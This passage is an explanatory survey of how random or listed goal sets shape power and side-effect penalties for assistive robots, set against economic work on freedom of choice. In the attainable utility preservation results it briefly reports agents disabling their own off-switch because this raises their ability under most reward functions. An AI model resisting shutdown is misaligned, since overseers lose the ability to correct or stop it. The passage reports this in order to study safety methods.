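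## How are goals sampled in practice, and what did the experiments find?

Most researchers who have built robots that plan for many goals generated the goals at random, rather than writing a list or taking one from a language model. A random goal is usually a reward function, so bread can score higher than soup without soup scoring zero. Researchers still have to choose the distribution that the goals are drawn from, so generating them at random is less neutral than it looks.

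### What is a choice worth to someone with random wishes?

Suppose each of the seven outcomes in the hallway gets an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An outcome the person cannot choose is worth 1/2 on average. A person who can choose among k outcomes takes the one with the highest value. The chance that all k values are below x is x^k, so the highest value averages k/(k+1). The workshop is therefore worth 3/4 and the kitchen 4/5.

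In 2019 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and four co-authors built a definition of power on this average, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over random reward functions R, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step. If an agent can move to any of k states in one step and stay there, its power under uniform rewards is k/(k+1).

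Choices have different values under other distributions. One distribution gives a single randomly chosen outcome the value 1 and the rest 0, so a choice among k of the seven outcomes is worth k/7 on average. Another, the uniform distribution on a simplex, divides one unit of value among all seven outcomes, with every division equally likely. The best of k outcomes is then worth (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / 7 on average.

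| Outcomes within reach | One wanted outcome | Independent uniform values | One unit divided at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 3 (workshop) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 4 (kitchen) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The robot prefers the kitchen to the workshop under all three distributions, but its willingness to take risks differs. Suppose it also has a worn master key that opens both rooms 60 per cent of the time and otherwise breaks, leaving the person with a single outcome. With one wanted outcome, the master key is worth 0.66 on average and the kitchen 0.57, so the robot tries the key. With independent uniform values, the key is worth 0.73 and the kitchen 0.80, so the robot chooses the kitchen. It also chooses the kitchen if it divides one unit of value at random. The choice of distribution determines how quickly extra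 options lose value, and therefore how willing the robot is to risk the options a person already has.

Random values don't solve the paint-colour problem either. Under independent uniform values, listing the shelf in three colours raises the workshop's score from 3/4 to 5/6, above the kitchen's 4/5. The workshop also scores higher than the kitchen under the other two distributions.

### Random goals as a brake on the robot

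The first experiments used random goals to make a robot careful. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) considered designers who give a robot a faulty reward function and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward function will be, so the robot tries to preserve its ability to do well on a set of other reward functions, which can be random. The method is called attainable utility preservation.

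For each auxiliary reward function R_i, the robot learns Q_i(s, a), the most discounted reward it could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s. It compares this with Q_i(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Its reward for an action is then

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the main task's reward and λ (lambda) determines how cautious the robot is. Suppose that the robot has three auxiliary rewards and could collect 8, 6 and 7 under them if it waited, but only 5, 6 and 2 after pushing a crate into a corner. The changes add up to 8 and the values after waiting to 21. With λ = 0.67, the setting in the experiments, the robot loses about 0.26 for the push.

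Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. By default, they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions for each trial, each assigning every state a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared the method with alternatives including an ordinary learner and relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises a robot for making states harder to reach.

| What the robot should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
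|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | passes | fails | passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to someone | passes | passes | passes |

Relative reachability in effect treats every state as a goal, whereas attainable utility preservation used random rewards. The results in the table give little reason to prefer one distribution of goals to the other, because the methods differed in other ways too. Relative reachability penalised only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation penalised any change in ability. A robot that disables its off-switch gains ability under almost every reward function, so a penalty on losses doesn't stop it. When Turner and colleagues changed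 attainable utility preservation to penalise only losses, it failed the off-switch test too, with the same random rewards. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopted their other design choices.

They were more surprised by how few random rewards the robot needed. In the crate world, five were enough to prevent the side effect, although none of them involved crates. They attribute this to a correlation between an agent's prospects under different reward functions, because an action that closes off many states is bad under most of those functions. Suppose an action permanently cuts off half of the states in which the robot might settle. Each random reward then has a 1/2 chance of being highest in one of the lost states, so the chance that none of the five is highest in a lost state is only 1/32. If the action cuts off 1 per cent of the states, that chance rises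 to 95 per cent, and the robot would need about 300 rewards to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

This method preserves the robot's own ability. Suppose the robot carries the only key and locks the kitchen as it leaves. It can unlock the door at any time, so what it can achieve hardly changes and the penalty is tiny, but the person in the hallway can no longer reach four outcomes. Heitzig and Potham likewise say that such methods measure what an action forecloses from the agent's perspective rather than human capability.

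### One reward in a world with billions of states

A table of random numbers, one for each state, is useless in a large world. A robot may never see the same state twice, and it cannot predict the value of one state from the value of a similar one, so it cannot learn how to collect the reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) faced this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* when they moved the method to SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The SafeLife agent moves around the grid and earns reward for tasks such as building grey cells or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

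To get a reward that the agent could learn, the researchers first had it move at random and collect 100,000 pictures of the grid. They trained a neural network to compress each picture into a single number and reconstruct the picture from it, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to earn this reward before starting the main task with the penalty. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

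| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues describe the single auxiliary reward as randomly generated. Nobody chose it by hand, but it was not drawn uniformly from all possible reward functions. It came from a network that learned to summarise the main ways in which the pictures differed, and the pictures came from places the agent happened to visit. They also tried a reward closer to an unstructured draw, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a coarse version of the picture. This cut side effects by 48 per cent in the task with randomly appearing cells but did little in the others. At this scale, the better results came from a reward that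 reflected the structure of the world, so they do not support using uniform weights over goals.

The agent caused more side effects with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, whereas adding rewards had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. However, according to the paper's description of the set-up, the network still produced only one number in these runs, so the extra rewards were copies or rescaled versions of the first. The runs are therefore weak evidence about whether a more varied set of goals would help.

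A simpler competing method used no goals and penalised every difference between the current grid and the starting one. It caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in the three tasks where nothing changed by itself. When new cells appeared at random, its agent wandered and usually earned no reward, because the grid kept changing regardless of the agent's actions.

For actions that the robot can undo, the choice of goals matters less. Turner and colleagues prove that if the robot can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its prospects in them differ by at most

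(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.97, as in SafeLife, the bound is 1 for a move that takes one step to undo and about 8.8 for one that takes ten. The largest possible difference between two states is about 33. So a robot that moves only between such states needs no particular distribution of goals to keep the loss small, and the distribution matters most for what it cannot easily reverse.

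### Tasks that somebody might set later

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Victoria Krakovna and four co-authors treated the random goals as tasks the robot might get after its current one. Each task is to reach a particular state. With a uniform prior over these states, the robot earns a bonus for being able to reach many of them quickly. This is the rule with one wanted outcome from the first table, applied to the robot's own future tasks.

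The bonus can give the robot a reason to interfere with other people. If the flatmate is about to eat the last loaf, every future task that needs a loaf would become impossible, so the robot does better by taking the bread away. Krakovna and her co-authors removed this incentive by comparing what the robot can do now with what it could have done if it had stayed passive. In a world without chance, the robot is credited for each goal with the smaller of these two capabilities. If the robot had done nothing, the flatmate would have eaten the loaf, so the second capability is 0 for any task that needs it. Those tasks therefore add 0 to the bonus whether or not the robot takes the loaf, and it has no reason to interfere.

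This solution would not suit a robot that is supposed to open doors. If the kitchen stays locked when the robot does nothing, bread has a capability of 0 in the comparison state. The smaller of the two numbers is then 0 even after the robot unlocks the kitchen, so the robot gets no credit for unlocking it. Heitzig and Potham's main objective makes no such comparison and rewards every increase in human power. Their robot therefore has a reason to leave the bread alone only if it also counts the flatmate's goals.

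Heitzig and Potham do compare with the present in their variant that helps a user without reducing long-term human power, but this comparison has a known weakness. In the pallet world, Turner and colleagues tested a version of their method that compared each result with the starting state, and the robot stopped the pallet on its way to the person. A rule that forbids any decline in people's power could likewise push the robot to intervene when that power is about to decline for reasons unrelated to the robot. Heitzig and Potham also note that the robot may have no action that satisfies such a rule.

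Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli formalised the underlying problem in 2022. In their model, the robot starts with a provisional reward function and learns the true one later. They show that the best plan balances the provisional reward against the robot's expected ability to pursue whatever objective it later learns. Suppose the robot could take a shortcut through the workshop that ruins one of four equally accessible outcomes. If the true reward will assign each outcome an independent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shortcut lowers the expected value of the best available outcome from 0.80 to 0.75. The shortcut is then worth taking only if it gains more than 0.05 in provisional reward (ignoring the discount).

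In this model the prior is a forecast of what the designers will ask for, so it can be right or wrong. If they nearly always ask for one of the other three outcomes, 0.05 is too high an estimate of the loss from the shortcut. A uniform prior would need supporting evidence, unlike the flat weights in Heitzig and Potham's score.

### From the robot's ability to the person's

Random rewards reappeared in 2024 in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, in which Vivek Myers and colleagues studied robots that help people by increasing their empowerment. Since empowerment ignores goals, it is unclear why a person with a particular goal should benefit. The researchers proved that a person's empowerment sets a lower limit on the reward the person can expect, averaged over possible reward functions. The proof assumes that reward functions are uniformly distributed on a simplex, that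 people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that they value the future almost as much as the present.

The theorem supports empowerment only to the extent that its prior is reasonable. A simplex prior over states gives every state the same average value, even states that differ only in where dust has settled, so people with such rewards would care about many things that real people ignore. The theorem also gives only a lower limit, which doesn't rule out that another robot could help more, since a robot can raise people's rewards without raising their empowerment.

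Myers and colleagues trained their robot without drawing random rewards, by having it learn a compressed description of how the person's actions affect later states and use that to estimate empowerment. In a gridworld with blocks, similar to the one Du and colleagues had used, the robot helped a simulated person more than Du and colleagues' method did, especially when there were many blocks. It also did better in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. The simulated players had definite tasks, such as delivering soup, so the results show that the method can help with those tasks, but they are not evidence about whether the theorem's assumption about rewards holds.

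In 2025 Heitzig and Potham combined the person's perspective with an explicit list of goals. They also ran a small learning experiment.

### The robot, the key and the door

The experiment used one map with a robot, a person, a key and a locked door. The person wanted to reach a green square but could not open the door. The robot did not know about the green square. Every open cell of the map was a possible goal, and all had equal weight. The reliability exponent was 2.

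The robot learned in two stages, using tables of values instead of neural networks. In the first stage, it learned how the person would act for each possible goal. To speed this up, Heitzig and Potham gave the simulated person small extra rewards for getting closer to the current goal. In the second stage, they kept this model of the person fixed, and the robot learned which of its own actions increased the person's power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped out of the doorway so that the person could pass.

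In the last step, the robot moved because the person could not reach any cell behind it while it blocked the way. A robot that had learned only to unlock doors might have stayed where it was. Nobody had rewarded this robot for any of the three steps or told it where the person wanted to go.

The test still gives little evidence about which goals to put on the list. Suppose the map had 12 open cells on the person's side of the door and 8 beyond it. Ignoring delay, unlocking the door would raise the person's power from log₂ 12 to log₂ 20, an increase of 0.74 bits. If each cell beyond the door counted only a tenth as much, power would still rise by 0.09 bits. The robot had no other task and only one door to open, so almost any weighting would have given it a reason to open the door. Only a list that left out the cells beyond the door would have removed that reason.

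Heitzig and Potham report no test with a different goal set, and no comparison with a robot that maximises empowerment or infers the person's goal. The green square was on the list of cells, so the experiment did not show what happens when the real goal is missing from it. A harder test would have used a map with two locked doors and a key that works only once. If one door led to an empty hall with 12 cells and the other to a kitchen with 3, a robot that counts cells would open the door to the hall.

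Five successes in five runs are also weak evidence of reliability. If the true success rate were only 55 per cent, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. All the runs used the same map, so they tested whether learning was stable there but didn't test whether the robot would cope with a different map. Heitzig and Potham call the experiment a proof of concept and ask for tests in large environments with real people.

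In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham vary the weights of goals in a calculation that involves no learning. The robot divides money between two people. Each feature of the world, such as whether a lamp is on, settles at random unless somebody pays one unit to set it. Each goal specifies the states of some features. With four features, four units of money and equal weights, an even split gives each person about 11 effective goals, while a three-to-one split gives them about 14 and 6. The robot prefers the even split because its formula protects the person with less power. They state that this remains true if goals that specify more features count for less, and even if a goal's weight doubles with each extra feature.

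So the weights do not always affect what the robot does. But here both people have the same goals and turn money into power in the same way, which means that changing the weights affects them equally. In the hallway, by contrast, extra weight for the mended chair helps only one room.

### How many goals does a robot need to draw?

In a small maze the robot can check every goal. If the list has millions of goals, it has to check a sample and scale up the result. The sum in the power formula equals the number of goals, N, multiplied by the average of C^ζ. In the learning method Heitzig and Potham propose, the robot draws goals uniformly and, after each draw, moves its estimate of the sum towards N × C^ζ for that goal.

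This estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy if few goals are attainable. Suppose the person can surely attain a share p of the goals and has no chance of attaining the others. After n independent draws, the typical error as a fraction of the true value is

√((1 − p) / (p × n))

If 1 per cent of the goals are attainable, 100 draws give a relative error of about 99 per cent. The robot needs almost 10,000 draws to reduce it to 10 per cent. For a given number of draws, the error depends on the share of goals that are attainable, not on the length of the list, so adding many far-fetched goals makes the estimate worse even though the formula gives them no weight.

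A running estimate with a constant learning rate also stays noisy, because it gives older draws less and less weight. At a rate of 0.1, which Heitzig and Potham used for the tables in their experiment, it is about as noisy as an average of 19 draws. If 60 per cent of the goals are attainable, the typical error is 19 per cent of the true value. If only 1 per cent are, it is more than twice the true value. The robot can avoid this by lowering the learning rate over time, but it then adapts more slowly when changes in its own policy alter what the person can attain.

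The later steps of the calculation turn some of this noise into bias. Because the logarithm curves downwards, overestimating the sum raises the estimated power by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With 1 per cent of the goals attainable and 1,000 draws, estimated power is about 0.08 bits too low on average, excluding the rare samples with no attainable goal. With 100 draws, 37 per cent of samples contain no attainable goal, for which estimated power is minus infinity. This can happen even though coverage guarantees that the full list includes a goal the person has already attained, because the sample may miss that goal.

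At the middling setting for inequality, the robot adds up one divided by each person's effective number of goals. Its estimates of these fractions are also biased. Averaged over samples of 1,000 draws, the estimate is about 13 per cent too high for a person who can attain 1 per cent of the goals, and about 1 per cent too high for someone who can attain 10 per cent. (These figures also leave out samples without any attainable goal.) The robot therefore gives slightly more weight to people with few options than its designer intended, and the size of this excess depends on the number of draws.

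A small constant added to the sum keeps the fraction finite. Heitzig and Potham also consider adding one, but to limit the error when the robot stops planning after a certain number of steps. They calculate that if the constant is 1, the inequality parameter has to rise from 1 to about 1.71. Otherwise the robot could again justify taking away one person's last binary choice by giving someone else enough power.

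A robot needs fewer draws to compare actions if it uses the same sampled goals for each action. Suppose there are 10,000 goals. Opening one door makes 100 of them attainable, and opening a second door makes those 100 and another 30 attainable. If the robot draws 1,000 goals separately for each door, the first door will look better by chance more than a fifth of the time. If it uses the same 1,000 goals for both, the first door can never look better, and the two tie only about 5 per cent of the time. Attainable utility preservation makes this kind of comparison by evaluating acting and waiting under the same random rewards.

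The robot can also draw some goals more often than others. Suppose all 100 attainable goals are among 500 that concern the person's immediate surroundings. If half of the draws come from these 500 and half from the other 9,500, far more draws hit an attainable goal. The robot must then divide each result by the probability of drawing that goal to correct for the uneven sampling. With this correction, 100 draws give a relative error of 30 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Without it, the robot would multiply the average result by 10,000 as before and estimate that the person can attain about 1,000 goals instead of 100.

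The correction works well only while the attainable goals are where the robot expects them. If one of the 9,500 distant goals becomes attainable and turns up in a sample of 100, it adds 190 to the estimate. Most samples would miss it. An action that makes an unexpected goal attainable for the person would therefore usually look worthless to the robot and occasionally far better than it is.

If the designer wants equal weights and samples goals unevenly only to save time, the robot should divide each result by the probability of sampling that goal. If the designer thinks some goals should count for more, perhaps because data show that people pursue them more often, the robot should also multiply each result by the goal's intended weight. When goals are sampled in proportion to their intended weights, the weight and the probability cancel up to a constant. A program that averages uncorrected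 results therefore weights goals by their sampling probabilities, even if the designer didn't intend that.

For large goal sets, Heitzig and Potham suggest a single neural network that takes a description of the goal as one of its inputs. After training on some goals, the network could estimate the capability for others, so evaluating thousands of them would take little compute. But its estimates would be least reliable for goals unlike those in the training sample. In August 2026 they announced a companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical tests. They expect the sums and averages in their formulas to help with estimation, at least when the parameter for uncertainty is 1, the only value at which the robot can compute its long-term score one step at a time.

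## Which goals deserve to be counted?

Economists faced a similar question when they tried to measure freedom of choice by comparing opportunity sets, the sets of options a person can choose from. Opening the kitchen gives the person in the hallway a set of four outcomes, and opening the workshop gives them a set of three. If we knew the person's tastes, we could check which set contains the outcome they like best. The economists wanted to compare such sets without knowing people's tastes.

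### Why three mild axioms lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that counts options. In the hallway example, soup alone and a mended chair alone offer equal freedom by the first axiom. They remain equal when bread is added to both, so soup and bread offer as much freedom as the chair and bread. Bread alone also offers as much freedom as a sharpened saw alone, and adding the chair to both makes bread and the chair equal to the saw and the chair. So soup and bread offer as much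 freedom as the chair and the saw. Similar swaps show that any three outcomes offer as much freedom as any other three.

By the second axiom, soup and a packed lunch offer more freedom than soup alone. Adding bread and coffee to both sides shows that the kitchen's four outcomes offer more freedom than soup, bread and coffee, and therefore more than the workshop's three.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms lead to the same ranking when every goal is either certain or out of reach. Their neutrality axiom has the same effect here as the first axiom, so objections to counting options also apply to their robot.

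Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that Pattanaik and Xu found counting too naive and took their theorem as a reason to drop or weaken an axiom. In their example, a train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom, so adding a red car to each implies that two cars in different colours offer as much freedom as a train and a car. They blamed the third axiom, which applies no matter how much the new option resembles the existing ones. The three colours of paint in the workshop raise the same problem.

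Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom. Suppose one person may only walk home and another may only hop home on one leg. Each has one option, but Sen thought it absurd to say that they have equal effective freedom, since almost anyone would rather walk. He also doubted that letting the first person hop as well would make them freer. A robot that counts options would run into this problem if the house had a cellar that offered five things nobody wants to do. It would score the cellar at 2.32 bits, higher than the kitchen's 2 bits.

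Van Hees replies to Sen that preferences determine how valuable someone's freedom is, but not how much of it they have. This distinction is reasonable for an economist who only wants to measure freedom. But a robot that opens doors based on that measurement needs to know which freedom is worth providing, so Sen's objection still applies to the robot.

### Counting what a reasonable person might want

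Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested an answer in 1982, before Pattanaik and Xu proved their theorem. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. An added option increases freedom if it is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the chooser's own tastes.

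Jones and Sugden also proved that these two principles conflict with the axiom that all single options offer equal freedom. Adding walking increases freedom when hopping is the only option, but adding hopping when walking is the only option leaves freedom unchanged. Walking alone therefore offers as much freedom as both together, and more than hopping alone, which contradicts the axiom.

A designer could apply the test by deleting every goal that no reasonable person would have. The state of having hopped home would then belong to no goal, but coverage requires every state to belong to at least one. The designer could fix this by adding a goal that contains every state, which everyone always attains. Someone who can only hop can then attain one goal, which gives 0 bits. Someone who can walk can attain two, which gives 1 bit, whether or not they can also hop, and this agrees with Sen. In the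 hallway, the extra goal reduces the kitchen's lead from 0.42 to 0.32 bits.

A fixed list can't deal with options that are worth having only when nothing better is available. Nobody prefers a burnt loaf to a good one, but a hungry person prefers it to a mended chair. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting the options that are best in the available set according to at least one reasonable preference. Under this rule the burnt loaf counts until a good loaf is available. If everyone at home would rather have fresh soup or bread than a packed lunch, only three of the kitchen's options count, so it ties with the workshop.

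Under this rule, one goal's contribution depends on which others are attainable, which Heitzig and Potham's independence axiom forbids. A related rule, from Puppe and Xu's *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, has a worse problem. To compare two sets of options, it pools them and counts how many options in each set are essential. An option is essential if removing it from the pool would reduce freedom. One test is whether the option is the best in the pool for somebody.

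Suppose everyone prefers a good loaf to a burnt, stale or flat one, but tastes otherwise vary enough that each remaining option is best for somebody. Then the three bad loaves beat the chair and the saw three to two, the chair and the saw beat the good loaf two to one, and the good loaf beats the three bad ones one to nothing. Puppe and Xu give an abstract version of this cycle. A robot that scores each state with a single number could not follow such a ranking.

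Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a more cautious comparison, in which one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference in a given group. This comparison cannot produce cycles, but it often leaves two sets unranked. If some people want soup and others want to mend a chair, it cannot rank the kitchen against the workshop. The robot could conclude only that opening both is at least as good as opening either one alone.

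Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 to give each preference a probability and average the utility of the best option across the preferences, so that there is an answer in every case. Foster notes that this can reduce to counting options when every logically possible ordering of them is equally likely. Those orderings include some that put hopping above walking. So counting can again match a uniform prior, but over whole orderings instead of single goals.

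The reasonable-preference test removes options that nobody wants, but not options that are nearly alike. If some people strictly prefer a red shelf and others a blue one, both shelves count as goals. If nobody cares about the colour, the designer can treat the shelves as one goal.

### Counting how different the options are

In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu revised their counting rule to deal with similar options. As Ryan (2012) explains in *Freedom of Opportunity*, someone first specifies which pairs of options are similar. The rule then sorts the options into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another, and counts the groups. If the only similar outcomes are shelves in different colours, the kitchen beats the workshop by four groups to three, however many colours there are. If soup, bread and a packed lunch also count as similar because they are all food, the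 workshop wins by three groups to two.

Van Hees objects that a yes-or-no judgement of similarity loses too much information. Under such a judgement, a blue train and a red bus would offer as much variety as a blue train and a glass of red wine. He therefore tried to use degrees of difference. His main assumption was that if two sets offer equal freedom, a new option adds more freedom to the set it differs from more. He first measured an option's difference from a set as its difference from the most similar option in that set.

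This leads to a contradiction with four shelves that are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres long. The 1-metre shelf alone offers as much freedom as the 4-metre shelf alone. Adding the 3-metre shelf to each adds more freedom to the 1-metre shelf, because it differs from that shelf by 2 metres and from the 4-metre shelf by only 1. The 2-metre shelf then differs by 1 metre from the shelf closest in length in either set, so adding it to both doesn't change which set offers more freedom. The shelves of 1, 2 and 3 metres therefore offer more freedom than those of 2, 3 and 4 metres. But adding the 2-metre shelf before the 3-metre shelf gives the opposite result. Van Hees found a similar contradiction when he measured the difference from the least similar option.

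Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe took another approach in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). They described options by their attributes and gave each attribute a weight λ. The diversity of a set S is

v(S) = Σ λ_A

where the sum runs over every attribute A that at least one option in S has. A second red car adds nothing to a set that already has one, because it brings no new attribute.

This fits Heitzig and Potham's framework well, because an attribute is a set of options just as a goal is a set of states. A person who can bring about any available outcome with certainty can attain every goal that contains one of those outcomes. In that case, if there is no discount and the designer lists and weights broad goals as well as specific ones, the sum inside the power formula equals Nehring and Puppe's measure. This requires dropping the neutrality axiom, because the weights differ.

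Suppose each of the seven outcomes has a weight of 1/4, and the designer adds four broader goals with a weight of 1 each: something to eat or drink, somewhere to sit, a working tool and a brighter room. The kitchen's total is 1 + 4/4 = 2 and the workshop's is 3 + 3/4 = 3.75, so the robot opens the workshop. Another designer might separate food from drink and treat all three workshop outcomes as "something fixed up". The kitchen's total is then 3 and the workshop's is 1.75, so the robot opens the kitchen. In both versions, listing the shelf in three colours adds only 1/2 to the workshop's total and doesn't change the decision. The weights make the robot less sensitive to small variations, but the designer's choice of broad categories determines which door it opens.

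### Asking people what they might want later

Kreps's work on flexibility suggests that the person could supply the goals. Besides a consistent ranking in which a larger menu is never worse, he assumed that if an option adds nothing to a menu, it adds nothing when the menu already contains further options too. He proved that anyone who ranks menus this way acts as if they were maximising

V(A) = Σ max U(a, s)

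where the sum runs over their possible future moods s, and the maximum is the value in that mood of the best option a on menu A.

Suppose the person's answers about menus fit three moods. When hungry, they like soup and bread equally. When sleepy, they want coffee, and when restless, they want to mend the chair. If satisfying each mood is worth 1, the kitchen scores 2 and the workshop scores 1. Soup and bread count once because they are substitutes for this person. The saw, the shelf and the packed lunch add nothing, so the robot can drop them from the list. If mending the chair is worth 3 when the person is restless, the workshop scores 3 and ranks above the kitchen.

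This method takes the goals from the person instead of a designer, but the person has a lot to compare. Seven outcomes make 127 possible menus and 8,001 pairs of menus. Puppe and Xu describe a simpler case in which the person can only say whether each option is at least as good as the status quo, which takes seven questions. The robot then counts only the acceptable outcomes, or all outcomes if none is acceptable. If the person accepts soup, coffee and everything in the workshop, the workshop scores higher, by three to two.

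People's answers also reflect what they have learned to expect. Foster imagines a graduate named Jill who wants to be a civil engineer but whose village pressures her to follow a chieftain's preferences. If a robot asked Jill which careers she might want, she might leave out engineering, and the robot would then count no loss of freedom when that career was closed to her. Such questions also require the personal data that Heitzig and Potham want to do without.

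### Lists of central capabilities

Heitzig and Potham say that Sen's capability approach inspired their measure. Sen defines capabilities as people's real freedoms to be and do things that they value and have reason to value. The "reason to value" condition matters for Jill, who may have good reason to value a choice of careers even if she has learned not to ask for one.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's environment. A list like this would keep the dust and the faulty lamps out of the goal set and protect important goals that a particular population neglects.

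The list is too general to determine which door to open. Access to the kitchen serves bodily health and, if the person shares the coffee, affiliation. Painting a shelf might count as play, but it is unclear whether sharpening a saw serves anything on the list. Official measures are even coarser. The Human Development Index, which Sen helped to develop, covers health, education and income, and could hardly distinguish bread from a mended chair.

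Adding up capabilities also conflicts with Nussbaum's view that a society can't make up for the lack of one by providing more of another. If a designer listed ten equally weighted goals, one for each capability, a person who could attain all of them would have 3.32 bits of power. Losing bodily health would reduce this by 0.15 bits, as much as losing play would. A designer who agreed with Nussbaum would have to set a minimum for each capability and forbid the robot from going below it.

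Sen declined to endorse a single definitive list of capabilities and wanted public discussion to settle which ones matter in each context. Heitzig and Potham also avoid such lists. They object to a 2024 proposal by Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, which applies the capability approach to AI systems, because it needs a list of fundamental capabilities. Such a list is hard to compile, they argue, citing the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's 2006 work on the capability approach in practice, and a robot would need a deep understanding of what the items mean. They make a similar objection to a 2025 proposal by Ryan Lowe and colleagues, including Heitzig, to base AI systems on people's values instead of their preferences.

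### Goals from language models

Heitzig and Potham expect goal sets to be easier to derive from language models if each goal is just a set of states. They argue that training such models mostly requires statistical data about people's goals, so the robot would need no data about a particular person's goals. This should reduce the risk of relying on a wrong model of that person.

They do not specify how to list the goals. A designer could ask a language model many times what someone in a house like this might want, and then match each answer to states in the robot's world model. The robot would not have to watch the person to build this list of goals, and the person could not change it by behaving oddly.

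The designer still has to choose the weights. Suppose 1,000 people in the data each name one thing they would want. Coffee gets 450 votes, soup 200, bread 150 and a packed lunch 100. The mended chair gets 60, the painted shelf 30 and the sharpened saw 10. The table shows the total weight behind each door under four rules.

| How the designer uses the data | Kitchen | Workshop | Kitchen's lead (bits) |
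|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome that anyone named counts equally | 4 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Outcomes named by at least 5% count equally | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Weight is the square root of the number of votes | 57.6 | 16.4 | 1.81 |
| Weight is the number of votes | 900 | 100 | 3.17 |

Weighting by votes favours the majority most strongly. Suppose both rooms are open and the robot could brick up the workshop. This would reduce the person's power by 0.81 bits with equal weights, but by only 0.15 bits with weights based on votes. With votes, a small improvement elsewhere could therefore justify it.

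Heitzig and Potham's protection for people with little power would not prevent this. Suppose the flatmate is a carpenter who never wants anything from the kitchen. After the workshop is gone, a robot with generic weights would calculate that she can still attain 90 per cent of what counts, and would regard her as no worse off than anyone else in the house. It could correct the mistake by giving her her own goal set, but that would require the individual data that the generic list was meant to replace.

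The method in the first row of the table avoids this by using the data only to find out which goals exist. A goal counts fully if even one person names it, which includes the carpenter's goals but could also include hopping home. The length of the list also depends on how many answers the designer collects. A goal that appears in one answer out of a thousand has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers, and a 63 per cent chance in 1,000. The answers will also include tomato soup, hot soup and a bowl of soup, and somebody has to decide which of these are the same goal.

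A prior based on such data is informative about people in general, but not about the particular person in the hallway. That may be the better aim for a robot that has to ignore dust without profiling anyone, but the designer then has to defend the data and how they turned them into weights.

### Who decides?

All of these methods need a reference group, the people whose possible wants determine what counts. Puppe and Xu list three interpretations of the preferences involved: one person's different points of view, the preferences of everyone in that person's society, or all the preferences a reasonable person might have. In the hallway, the person decides under the first interpretation, their neighbours also have a say under the second, and whoever defines "reasonable" decides under the third. Jones and Sugden took the set of reasonable preferences as given, without specifying who should define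 it.

The residents could try to decide together, but Ryan points out that combining several preferences into one ranking of menus resembles the problem of social choice, where impossibility results are common. Some menus contain only one option, so ranking the menus includes ranking the options themselves. Suppose three residents have these preferences:

- The first prefers soup to the chair and the chair to the shelf.
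- The second prefers the chair to the shelf and the shelf to soup.
- The third prefers the shelf to soup and soup to the chair.

A majority prefers soup to the chair, another prefers the chair to the shelf, and a third prefers the shelf to soup, so a robot that followed majority votes could not rank these three outcomes. Counting avoids the problem by treating all single options as equal, which is the axiom Sen rejected.

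If the goals come from a language model, the company that trained it and the designer who wrote the questions make many of the decisions about which goals to count. The residents may not know that anyone made these decisions. A designer could publish the list and let residents add missing goals, so that a carpenter could add one that involves a saw. But if every added goal counted equally, she could also give painting more weight by adding forty goals that differ only in the colour of the paint.

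## How can a badly chosen goal set mislead the robot?

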